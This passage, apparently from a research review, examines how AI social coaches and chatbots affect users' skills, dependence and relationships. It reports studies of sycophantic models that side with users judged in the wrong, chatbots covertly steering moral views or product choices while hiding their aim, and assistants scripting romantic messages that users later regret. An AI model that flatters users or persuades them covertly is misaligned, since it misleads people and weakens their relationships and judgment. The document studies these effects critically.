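Real people often give poor feedback too. If Maya writes something hurtful, her sister may answer "fine" and say nothing more for a week. This could happen for years without Maya learning which sentence was hurtful. Someone who misjudges their own messages and gets no clear reaction to them can't tell what to correct. A coach can point to the sentence, explain what is wrong with it and suggest an alternative. In CARE, counsellors who had seen more good examples of empathy in their feedback showed more empathy later, though good examples of questions and reflections had no such clear effect.

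An ordinary chatbot is probably a worse practice partner than the ones in these trials. Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026) explains that models tend to be too cooperative for users to learn how to resolve conflicts by practicing with them. The CARE team worked with therapists to write rules for each simulated patient, such as not disclosing too much at first, and the system checked every reply against them. If Maya asks a chatbot to play her sister without such rules, it may forgive her after one mediocre apology, which would teach her that such an apology is enough.

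Feedback can also go wrong. One counsellor in CARE got corrections on six of seven replies, concluded that the AI would correct anything they wrote, and worried about becoming a "generic text counselor". Another, who had experience with addiction, thought the AI kept recommending empathy for a patient when the urgent question was whether his children were safe. That counsellor knew enough to ignore the advice, but a beginner might not.

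CARE shares the main limits of Lend an Ear. It lasted 75 minutes and tested people on simulated patients, with no later check on whether they had kept the skill. It also had no group that went without practice.

### What remains when the help stops

Coaches like CARE give feedback after the user has tried writing a message. Most people who use an assistant for a difficult message get help before trying it themselves, so they may stop learning. Louie and colleagues gave feedback only after each message, partly because earlier research had found that live suggestions can make learners rely on them too much.

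*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides the longest-running evidence on live suggestions. It covers 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an assistant, based on GPT-3, that read each chat and suggested what to say. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled agents gained most, while the quality of the best agents' chats fell slightly.

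The assistant sometimes broke down for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, which showed how agents worked without it. During these outages, their chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before the company introduced the assistant. Agents who had used it for three months were faster than before when it failed, but those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. This pattern suggests that agents had learned from the assistant, since agents who merely relied on its suggestions should have fallen back to their old speed or below it.

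How agents had used the AI also mattered. Those who followed its suggestions closely in their first month were faster during outages, while those who often departed from them were not, even after long access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learn by trying a suggestion, such as a warmer greeting or a summary of the problem, and seeing how the customer responds. An agent who never tries an unfamiliar phrase doesn't find out that customers like it.

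The estimates are rough because outages were rare. The gain was also larger during outages than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%), perhaps because customers brought different problems at those times. Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them most closely may have been quicker learners anyway. Most importantly, the outage analysis measured only speed. A shorter chat about payroll may be a better one, but Maya wouldn't count shorter phone calls with her sister as progress.

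*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, also found that an assistant raised customers' ratings of the weakest agents most and lowered their ratings of the strongest. It leaves open whether agents gain or lose skill in the long run.

Experiments on schoolwork suggest that people become dependent on AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

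| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, experiment 1 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, experiment 2 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The fractions result from experiment 1 is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak students could meet this cutoff with AI help and not without it. Experiment 2 fixed the problem by testing everyone beforehand. The drop in correct answers was then smaller (*d* = −0.20), and the rise in skipping could have been chance. In the reading experiment, both differences were clear.

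The damage was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for answers. In experiment 2, 61% said they had mainly used it this way, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. All these groups had done about equally well beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, which could also explain why they gave up.

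These experiments lasted about fifteen minutes and covered arithmetic and reading, so they provide little direct evidence about tact, especially since a quarrel has no right answer to look up. But people ask for help in similar ways. "Write the message for me" resembles "answer?", and "why would this hurt her?" resembles a request for a hint. Maya can also give up, by leaving her sister's message unanswered.

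The support agents had to judge each suggestion before sending it, saw what the customer did next, and did this for months. Someone can copy the answer to a fraction problem without doing any of that. So I expect Maya to learn something from an assistant that writes her messages if she reads them critically and notices how her sister replies. If she pastes them in and puts the phone away, she may learn nothing, or become less patient than she was.

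### Using the coach less

If coaching works, people should eventually need less of it. Wan and Hwang found some signs of this in their interviews with 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others. About half thought the advice had improved their relationships, and they tended to use AI less over time. Those who saw little effect mostly kept using it, for help with the conversation at hand or for comfort.

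Some of those who cut back said they had learned what they needed. Jimmy, an automotive technician, had kept asking the AI what to do next while courting his girlfriend, because he couldn't pick up on hints. He says he can now handle similar situations himself. Maggie, a teacher, noticed that the AI always began with empathy and ended with its suggestions. She now starts difficult conversations by acknowledging the other person's good intentions, and then says what she thinks.

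Others cut back because they were afraid of depending on AI, which doesn't show that they had learned the skill. Coco, another teacher, wondered whether the good communicator she became with AI was really her, and whether she would still communicate well if she stopped using it, which she could test by stopping for a month.

Jimmy may also need less advice because he now has a girlfriend. Wan and Hwang spoke to each person once and relied on what people reported about themselves, so they couldn't check whether anyone had become more skilful. But if the pattern holds up, falling use could mean that a coach had succeeded, and a company that judged its coach by how often people came back would miss this.

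In a trial now under way, supervisors will rate employees' work before and after coaching. De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava (2026), in *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, registered a plan to assign about 200 employees of a large financial firm to either a certified human coach or an AI coach. Most of the outcomes, though, are questionnaires about how the employees see themselves as leaders. The coaching runs until March 2027 and the trial until July.

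The trial is large enough to detect a difference between human and AI coaching of about *d* = 0.4, but it could miss a smaller one. Everyone gets either a human or an AI coach, so if both groups improve equally, the results won't show whether the coaching helped or people simply got better at their jobs over those months.

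## Does AI advice change what people expect of friends and partners?

Suppose Maya tells an assistant about Sunday's phone call with her sister and asks whether she went too far, rather than asking it to draft a message. It answers that she was being honest and has every right to set limits, so she doesn't call back to apologise. A researcher who studied only her messages would miss the assistant's influence, because it didn't write any of them. If she gets that answer after every quarrel, she may get used to waiting for other people to apologise first. She may also start to expect her friends to see her side as quickly as the assistant does.

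The assistant has only Maya's account. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, researchers could reverse models' verdicts on a quarrel by changing details such as the pronouns or the tone of the story. The main worry is sycophantic AI, which affirms the user's views and conduct whether or not they deserve it.

### Who was in the right

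*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed what people had done or planned to do. The researchers used 3,027 open questions asking for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful conduct such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models affirmed the harmful conduct in 47% of the statements describing it.

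The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' conduct 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On the open questions, people affirmed the conduct 39% of the time, so a gap of 48 points would put the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. But these rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which left only 885 answers to the open questions for a typical model. Some newer models are less sycophantic. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

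Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person the forum had blamed in one of four quarrels, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's conduct. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel they had been in and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, take the first step or change their behaviour.

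| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, with the affirming AI | Willingness to repair, with the affirming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, replies varied in warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Judging from the margins of error, the effects there were roughly *d* = 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 for willingness to repair. After a disapproving reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

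Affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be part of the explanation. A warmer tone made no clear difference to the effects. People trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much. Telling users that they are talking to an AI, as someone who holds the process view might recommend, would therefore offer little protection.

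Participants also rated the affirming replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice. But they gave these ratings minutes after a flattering answer and hadn't seen the other reply, so the ratings hardly count as considered approval. If a developer relied on them, the approval view would seem to support choosing the AI that left people less willing to apologise.

On the character view, being able to admit fault matters whether a person wants to be blunt or gentle. In the imagined quarrels, voters had already found the person to be in the wrong, so the drop in willingness to apologise looks like a loss. The drop is harder to judge in the real quarrels because nobody established who was at fault. Someone whose partner often humiliates them may be better off apologising less. Myra Cheng, who led the research, told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the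 skills to deal with difficult social situations. Her experiments don't test this, because they measured what people intended after a single exchange.

### Do friends take sides too?

In July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment on the study, in *Science*. Meng accepts that affirming replies reduced people's willingness to make amends, but questions the human standard the researchers used to judge the models. His main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically". If Maya called her best friend after the quarrel, the friend would probably take her side too. Meng adds that a less agreeable AI might also seem less empathetic.

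In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers agree that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They chose judges with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as neutral. Their results also held when they used paid online workers as the standard. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than these judges did.

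Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, also object to the Reddit standard because people on Reddit tend to be argumentative, so they compared live conversations instead. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it. The AI affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations and the human advisers in 47%. Both the AI and the human advisers rarely challenged people openly.

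People go along with each other too, but in this test the AI went along much more. Part of the gap may come from how little the human advisers wrote. They averaged 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525, so they had fewer opportunities to affirm. They were also strangers, so we still don't know how close friends would compare.

The AI also adapted its advice to the person. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But this adaptation had no clear effect on what people decided. They gave an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and these differences could be chance.

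### Compared with neutral advice, or with none

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that affirmed people with one that disapproved of them. In the live chats, the affirming AI endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. So the results could mean that ordinary AI makes people more stubborn, or that a critical AI makes them more apologetic than they would otherwise be. The study had no group that got neutral advice or no advice, so we can't tell which. The researchers say they left out a neutral reply because people often interpreted it as approval.

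In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, they looked at how a single conversation affected people's views of a conflict. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

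These findings can both be true. Suppose willingness to apologise averages 4.5 after a sycophantic AI, 4.6 after a neutral one and 5.0 after a disapproving one. The sycophantic AI would differ from the disapproving one by 0.5 but from the neutral one by only 0.1, which a study could easily miss. Most of the effect would then come from criticism that made people reconsider.

There are other possible explanations. The experiments measured different things, and Maya might not blame her sister any more than before but still feel less need to call first. People may also have taken the neutral AI's answers as approval, in which case both groups would have felt affirmed. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a step that removed validating language from those answers.

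In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or whether to give money to others, then had them decide. Some got advice from an AI and others got none. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the advice than without it. Even a version told to be more sycophantic didn't push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn from the information in the advice and allow for the flattery they have come to expect.

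This may not work as well in a quarrel. An AI can tell a user things about investing that they don't know, but everything it knows about Maya's sister comes from Maya. It can still suggest how her sister might see things. Some people Wan and Hwang interviewed said AI had helped them this way during conflicts with parents or partners. It suggested to one man that his parents knew how sensitive he was and had feared grief would overwhelm him.

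### Feeling understood

A sycophantic AI could make Maya's sister seem less understanding by comparison, even if it doesn't turn Maya against her. Ibrahim and colleagues investigated this in five further studies with 3,075 people, using versions of GPT-4o.

Researchers first asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal problem, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants considered understanding and care (*d* = 0.77) and reassurance about their own worth (*d* = 0.64) much more important when they came from a person. They valued practical advice about equally from either. Yet when 391 other people discussed a problem with an AI, those with a sycophantic version felt they got more care (*d* = 0.54) and reassurance (*d* = 0.73) than those with a neutral one. They didn't rate its practical advice as clearly better.

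In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with one of the two AIs. Those who had the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the person they had named understand (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already discussed the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). These effects are small, and people reported what they expected from a conversation, not how one went. But the second effect could matter for Maya's habits, because if she feels she has finished discussing Sunday's call before she phones anyone, she may never hear a friend say that she was unfair.

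The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had none. The topics included ending a friendship, refusing to help someone and neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise and agreeing with it could do harm, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

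People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 (*d* = 0.20). They didn't spend less time with others or feel significantly less understood by them. Both groups felt more understood by other people than by the AI, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

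Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that an AI that makes people feel understood without effort can raise the standard they hold their friends to. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers assigned people to an AI but didn't control how understood they felt. Someone disappointed with their friends that month might also have warmed to the AI.

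We also don't know whether people who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied than they would have been without AI. The researchers measured satisfaction every week, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which people gave up AI assistants, comes closer to that comparison.

These results complicate the approval view. People in the sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them, so they would probably have approved of the AI if asked. They could also have become slightly less satisfied with their friends without suspecting that the AI was the cause. To give considered approval, they would need to know about both effects.

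The evidence of harm is weaker on the character view. The sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, which includes willingness to admit one may be wrong. It also didn't lead people to rate themselves significantly more favourably than others. But Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test how well people handled disagreement, and they warn that people could lose social skills if they had fewer or shallower conversations with others.

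### Whom people turn to next

Over the same three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than the neutral group's (*d* = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't show that people gradually turned away from their friends. They also spent as much time with others as before, so they may only have added the AI as another source of advice.

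*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, tested whether an assistant has stronger effects when it has more information about its user. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. For one group, the AI had summaries of their earlier conversations. For another, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and for the third, it had no information about them.

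Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI with each session, found it more useful and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session (*d* = 0.19), and personalisation made no detectable difference to this increase. In the three-week study, people also felt increasingly understood by an AI that kept no memory of earlier conversations. So turning off an assistant's memory might not stop Maya from growing attached to it.

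After the five days, people also considered it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. Adjusting for their initial comfort, they were 0.62 points less comfortable asking a friend for advice than asking the AI. Comfort with asking other people fell in the group whose AI knew nothing about them and in the group whose AI remembered earlier conversations. In the group whose AI had the questionnaire profile, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an AI working from a profile seems more like a machine and so doesn't replace a friend as easily. For friends, the difference between the profile group and the group without personalisation could also be due to chance.

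Every participant used an AI, so the changes could have other causes, such as spending five days answering questions about AI and relationships. The study also measured how comfortable people felt about asking a friend, but not whether they asked friends less often. The character view would count asking less often as a loss only if it left people less able to confide in others or to hear criticism. On the approval view, it would matter whether they had wanted to rely less on friends, as someone who had always felt like a burden might.

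### Choosing the AI, and following its advice

In their final study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, without labels, and choose which one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

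This is better evidence of approval than the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because people had tried the alternatives. But each trial lasted only three turns, so people could learn how an AI feels to talk to but not how it affects a friendship. People may also want only limited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed their AI less and found it less useful when it was made more sycophantic. Users' ratings of real conversations in which an AI may have disempowered them raise similar doubts about whether liking an answer means endorsing it.

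Many people also act on what an AI tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% said they had.

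These figures are self-reported, and the high rate in the hobby group suggests that many people say yes easily. Taking advice to call one's mother is also different from taking advice to leave one's husband. However, people weren't significantly less likely to follow advice that the researchers rated as higher-stakes.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than people who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on something that troubled them. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference between the groups. Among people who followed the advice, those advised on a personal problem were no more likely than those advised on a hobby to say it had made them feel better.

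On the approval view, a developer therefore can't assume that people who follow advice are glad they got it. The lack of a gain in well-being doesn't show that they regretted it either, since an honest talk with a sister can be worth having even if it leads to two unhappy weeks. On the character view, how people would handle the next problem matters more. Luettgau and colleagues didn't test whether those who followed the advice had learned to solve such problems themselves or only that they could ask again.

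## Do people notice the influence, and do they stand by it later?

People tend to like a chatbot that takes their side, even when it leaves them less willing to apologise. On the approval view, that counts for little unless they could see how the chatbot was affecting them and would still be glad of it later. Maya can't give considered approval to a change she hasn't noticed. If the assistant has also changed how she judges the result, her approval is partly due to its influence.

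On the process view, hidden influence can be wrong even if everyone is happy with it afterwards. This will seldom conflict with the approval view if people usually notice how an assistant affects them. But if they usually don't notice and are content anyway, a great deal of influence will be acceptable on the approval view and wrong on the process view.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

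The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), in which Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper defines three forms of situational disempowerment: false beliefs, value judgments that aren't the person's own, and actions that conflict with the person's values.

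An assistant could cause any of the three in Maya. It could convince her that her sister spent the last loan on a holiday, when the money went to rent. It could call her sister "toxic", and Maya could accept that judgment even though she cares more about loyalty than about being treated well. Or Maya could see the situation clearly and want to be kind, but send a cold message because she was tired and the assistant had written it.

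A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, because it doesn't include what the sister did with the money or what Maya values. So the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the way patients depend on a doctor to understand their own health, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never misuses that dependence. Claude models rated this potential on a scale from none to severe, and over 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's.

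Severe potential was rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

In one pattern, users had Claude manage their romantic conversations message by message, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Users asked for "the script", appeared to send it nearly unchanged, and came back for the next one.

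In one group of about 50 cases, users regretted sending messages that Claude wrote or coached to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", though these may not be exact quotations because a model summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy. Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in about 270 conversations, or 0.018% of the total. For comparison, the researchers analysed some 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential for this.

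The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which someone seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. The share was much lower than average when someone seemed to have acted or judged against their own values.

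That last result is partly a product of the method, since expressions of regret were among the signs the models checked for. The result for false beliefs is more informative. People can't object to a belief as false while they still hold it, so their approval is not evidence that nothing went wrong.

The ratings have other limits. They apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and don't show how the same people would have rated a different answer. The transcripts don't include the reply from the person who got the scripted message, and the researchers couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. Someone who regretted a message a week later had little reason to go back and tell Claude, so 0.018% is probably too low. But people also regret texts they wrote themselves, and the study has no figure for how often.

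### Five minutes on right and wrong

Experiments can show more directly whether a chatbot changed someone. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong judge eight scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. The participants rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), then talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

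For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and secretly tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for a milder view if the rating was above 5 and a harsher one if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants rated each scenario again right afterwards, and 47 of them rated the scenarios once more 14 to 16 days later.

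| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a harsher view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a milder view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The paper reports very large effects, with *d* between about 0.7 and 1.6 straight after the chat and above 2 for the harsher view at follow-up. Dividing the same changes by the ordinary spread between people gives smaller figures of about 0.6 to 1. According to the abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the further change was small enough to be due to chance.

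The bigger problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate the same thing twice (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the high and low ratings from the unrelated chats about dogs and cats. Those ratings hadn't moved after five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings fell even though no chatbot had argued about them, so some of the lasting shift towards milder views would probably have happened without persuasion. Thinking about a case for five minutes may also make people less extreme, and the unrelated chats don't rule that out.

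*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* provides stronger support for a lasting effect, with two preregistered experiments and nearly 16,000 exchanges in total. One chatbot followed deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong even if they lead to good results, and another followed utilitarian principles, under which the right act is the one with the best overall result. People moved towards the principles of the chatbot they had talked to, and the shift had faded only slightly after two weeks.

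The researchers conclude that the people in Hong Kong didn't notice the influence, because participants found the persuading chatbot as likeable and as convincing as the one that talked about pets. That is weak evidence. A person can like a salesman and still know he is selling something, and nobody seems to have asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds. The change was also narrow. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offender shifted much less consistently than their views on how wrong the act was, so a new moral judgment may not lead to new conduct.

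### Writing with a slanted assistant

Studies of writing assistants did ask people what they had noticed. In the first well-known one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others got suggestions as they typed from GPT-3, which the researchers had set to favour one side.

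The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.19).

Only 10% of people who shared the assistant's view noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. If the same holds for manners, Maya would quickly notice an assistant that kept making her ruder, but might miss one that made her gentler than she had intended, because she already wanted to be gentler.

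*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant that favoured it. On a five-point scale, their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The second experiment covered topics such as fracking and the death penalty. The researchers had recorded everyone's views weeks earlier, so they could see individuals' views shift. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

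People's views may have shifted because they work out what they think partly from what they have written, much as Maya may come to like tact by acting tactfully. But copied text can't fully explain the shift, because it also occurred among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggestions.

These assistants had a strong, deliberate slant, and the topics were political. A coach that leans towards soft wording might have less effect, or it might have more because people use it every day. The experiments also didn't test whether the new views lasted.

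### When a warning helps

In the second of these experiments, the researchers warned some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither the warning nor the later explanation reduced the shift. The failure of the later explanation matters for the approval view. If a developer revealed hidden influence to Maya at the end of the year and asked whether she approved, she would be answering with the views the influence had given her.

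A test closer to social coaching had the same result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had also harmed people's relationships.

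The banners about agreement made people trust the chatbot slightly less and reduced their wish to use it again (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18). They had no clear effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends, although the results are consistent with a small benefit. People felt as understood by the chatbot as before. They seem to have believed the warning but not applied it to themselves.

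A more specific disclosure did reduce the influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a label saying it was AI. The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

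General warnings may fail because they don't tell people what to discount. Science News compares the warning about the biased writing assistant to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Someone who knows that a chatbot was told to argue for a certain policy can look for what it leaves out. But the experiments also differ in other ways, and even the full disclosure removed only half of the effect.

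It would also be hard to copy with an AI coach. If a messaging program lists the softest reply first because users tap it most, its developer has no secret instruction to reveal. The developer would have to measure the suggestions' effect and tell Maya something like "over six months, people who use these suggestions apologise twice as often".

### Approval first and regret later

At least three things could explain why the flagged Claude conversations got high ratings even though some users bitterly regretted what they had done.

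People may misjudge their own interests. They rate a conversation once they have a good message but before anyone has answered it. The writing experiments make this plausible, as do the high ratings from people who had apparently come to believe something false. If this is the main explanation, approval should fall as people see the consequences or learn how the assistant influenced them.

Or they may sincerely want to defer. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and they don't treat deference as disempowering in itself. Most of these users asked for the script themselves. A shy man may not want to become good at flirting by text, just as most people don't want to prepare their own tax return. The 54.6% of people who chose a sycophantic AI after trying three kinds may also have known what they were choosing. If so, the approval is real, and an assistant that insisted on teaching the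 shy man would be overriding what he wants.

The third possibility is that few people regret it. About 270 of the 13,000 conversations, or 2%, showed signs of people acting against their values. The high ratings and the regret could then come from different people, without anyone having changed their mind. Even so, 2% of the users of a popular assistant is a large number of people. The study also found that signs of actual harm were more common among users who were in distress or strongly attached to Claude, so the rate among them could be high even if the average is low.

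The existing data fit all three, and each may be true of some users. To tell them apart, researchers would have to go back to everyone who sent a scripted message, including those who never mentioned it again, and compare each person's later verdict with the rating they gave at the time. They would also need a comparison group that wrote its own messages, ideally by random assignment, because

regret due to the script = regret with a script − regret without one.

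Suppose 18% of people with a script regret their message a month later. If 15% of those who wrote their own also do, the script accounts for only 3 percentage points, and most of the regret is about being turned down. If only 5% do, the script accounts for 13 points, and the high ratings at the time were misleading.

Even if people had little regret later, researchers wouldn't know whether they had wanted to defer to the assistant or had just taken what it offered. To find out, researchers could first describe how finished scripts and help with writing one's own each tend to affect people who use them for months, then let participants choose between the two. If some still chose the script and stood by it later, that would be the best evidence that they sincerely wanted to defer.

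Low regret could also mean that people never noticed the influence. One way to check is to tell them about it and let them choose again. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book, some of them with a chatbot that was secretly promoting a fifth of the titles. When the chatbot openly pushed those titles but didn't say why, 61% of people picked one, compared with 22% of those using an ordinary search page, and fewer than one in four noticed any bias. Everyone could then keep the book or swap it for a dollar, and about a third kept it. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that a chatbot had tried to persuade.

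So most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it once they knew. Researchers could test coaching the same way, by showing Maya how her assistant had steered her and asking whether she would like her old manner back. But a year's habit is much harder to give up than a dollar book, and if Maya said no, she might endorse the change or it might just have taken hold. Asking her in January as well would show whether her earlier and later views differ, but not how much weight each should get.

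## How can effects over months and years be measured?

Suppose Maya was blunt in January and is tactful by December. Her coach may have caused this, but she may also have found a calmer job or grown older. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that adults tend to gain self-control over the years and that older people give more priority to close relationships. An evaluator who only compared Maya's behavior in January and December would credit the coach with all of the change.

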